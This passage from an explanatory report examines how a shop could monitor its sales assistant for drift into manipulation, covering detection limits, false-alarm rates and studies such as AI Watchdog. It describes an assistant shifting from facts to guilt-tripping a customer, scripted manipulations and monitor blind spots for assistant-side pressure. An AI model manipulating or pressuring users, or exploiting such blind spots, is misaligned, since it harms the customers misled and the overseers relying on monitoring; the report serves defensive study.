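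Some of the signs even moved in the wrong direction. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity between its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A model can be consistently wrong, so an assistant that repeats the same false deadline to every customer would also look stable by this measure.

Part of the problem is that one conversation contains little data. For a monitor that averages right and wrong answers over *W* turns in *m* conversations, Şenol derives the smallest drop δ it can reliably find:

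δ ≥ (z₁₋α σ₀ + zβ σ₁) / √(mW)

Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, before and after the drop. The two *z* values depend on the permitted false alarm rate α and the desired recall β. For a starting accuracy of 80%, 20 turns, 5% false alarms and 80% recall, the limit is a drop of 24 percentage points with one conversation, 10 points with six and 5 points with eighteen. In simulations, the actual detectors needed larger drops, about 50 points with one conversation and about 10 points with eighteen pooled.

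Manipulation scores carry more information per turn than right-or-wrong answers, so these limits don't apply directly to Dana's conversation. But the shop could still use the same idea by averaging the scores at turn five across thousands of conversations, which could reveal a rise too small to detect in any single one. That would show that the assistant tends to drift, which the shop could then fix, but it wouldn't identify Dana as a customer who had been misled.

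The shop should also take its reference level from conversations that people have checked. If it used the opening turns of each chat instead, pushiness would count as normal for an assistant that was pushy from the start. Successful past sales, like those in the matchmaking study, would be a poor reference for the same reason.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is bad and the shop uses a monitor with Corll's recall and false alarm rate. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 are bad and the monitor catches about 91 of them. It also flags 1.2% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or about 1,199, so only about 7% of its alarms are correct.

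With *b* as the share of bad conversations, *r* as recall and *f* as the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is:

rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

| Bad conversations | Alarms correct at 90.8% recall and 1.2% false alarms | Alarms correct at 88.3% recall and 12.3% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.0% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 43% | 6.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 89% | 44% |

The last column uses RECAST's figures. Corll reports that 81.5% of alarms were correct, but about one in 18 conversations in that test was an attack, a far higher share than most operators would see.

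One in 1,000 isn't an extreme assumption for sales. In the trial on 100 websites, the audited rates imply that about 0.6% of the trained sales agent's conversations contained an unsupported claim and about 0.04% contained a prohibited tactic. The right figure for Dana's shop depends on what the shop counts as bad and how well its assistant behaves.

If one conversation in 1,000 is bad, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, with recall unchanged, for half the alarms to be correct. A second check could get close to this. If a slower monitor examined every alarm, confirming 90% of the real cases and dismissing 95% of the false ones, the shop would be left with about 82 real cases and 60 false alarms. But this works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. If both flag enthusiasm as pressure, the second will confirm many of the first one's errors.

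The response to an alarm matters as much as how often the alarm is right. If an employee spent two minutes on each of the 1,290 alarms, finding 91 bad conversations would take about 43 hours. Adding a reminder of the shop's honesty rule to the assistant's instructions takes almost no effort, so the shop could tolerate many false alarms if that were the response. Ending the chat at every alarm would mainly cut off customers whose conversations were fine.

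### Watching the assistant instead of the user

Most of these monitors look for users with bad aims. Corll's formula doesn't score the assistant's messages, and Lin and colleagues trained RECAST on attacks by users. Dana has no bad aims and only asks about repair costs.

Mishra and colleagues' signals do use the assistant's replies, but they would probably also miss the assistant's shift from facts to guilt in Dana's case, because all three could stay flat. The conversation never leaves the service plan, so it stays close to the opening request. The assistant reveals no private facts. It also never refuses anything, so its refusal rate can't fall.

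*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a live monitor of the assistant, an animated dog that sits beside the chat and barks when a reply seems manipulative. After each exchange, a separate language model checks for five problems, including flattery, favouring a brand and introducing a topic the user never raised.

The researchers tested it with 150 people who planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot. Each task contained five scripted manipulations. Without any intervention, participants went along with 71.7% of them. A dismissible warning at the moment of detection reduced this to 53.7%. When participants had to write a response to the warning before continuing, the rate was 63.0%, and the difference from no intervention could be due to chance. Briefing people in advance didn't significantly reduce the rate either.

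Participants could also flag suspicious messages themselves, but 80% never correctly flagged one. A warning can therefore change what people do even if they don't become better at spotting manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, which tested labels on manipulative replies, reports that early users found a detailed panel beside the chat overwhelming and largely ignored it. They preferred short tags on the messages. Both results support putting brief warnings in the conversation itself.

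But AI Watchdog judges one exchange at a time. It can't detect that a customer has already refused twice, and it may struggle with a topic that is suspicious only because nobody had mentioned it before. Two of the researchers checked a sample of messages with the same limited view. Both confirmed all 12 harmful suggestions, but one confirmed only five of the eight slipped-in topics and the other seven. The difference is in the expected direction, though the sample is tiny.

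The shop could monitor the assistant over a whole conversation by feeding scores like these into a cumulative sum. If it ran the model itself, it could add readings from activation probes. The weak point would be the turn scores, because no formula for combining them can correct for a judge that measures the wrong thing. The *DISARM* pilot shows this risk, since its text classifier was unreliable.

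Accounts of the safeguards companies already use give little detail. Corll cites products from Cloudflare, Amazon and Microsoft that check requests before they reach a model. Mishra and colleagues say, without giving a source, that production systems often repeat policy reminders, trim old messages or end a session after repeated violations. Neither account describes a company that monitors whether its own assistant's sales tactics are getting worse.

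None of these studies tests a monitor on a persuader that starts out fair and becomes less so. The 13,000 conversations from Yue and colleagues seem only partly suitable for such a test. People have already scored 300 of them, but each conversation has one score per tactic, so someone would have to score the turns separately. The assistant also has a hidden goal in every conversation, so there are no honest conversations for measuring false alarms, and four turns leave little time for a warning.

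A fair test would compare conversations in which the assistant stays within the shop's rules with an equal number in which it starts within them and breaks them at a turn that human readers had marked. Both groups would have the same product, the same kinds of customer and the same number of turns, so that a monitor couldn't tell them apart by source or length. Measuring the false alarm rate would require a large number of conversations in which the assistant keeps the rules. With 1,000 of these and a true rate of 0.09%, the monitor would raise about one false alarm, far too few to tell whether it had met the target.
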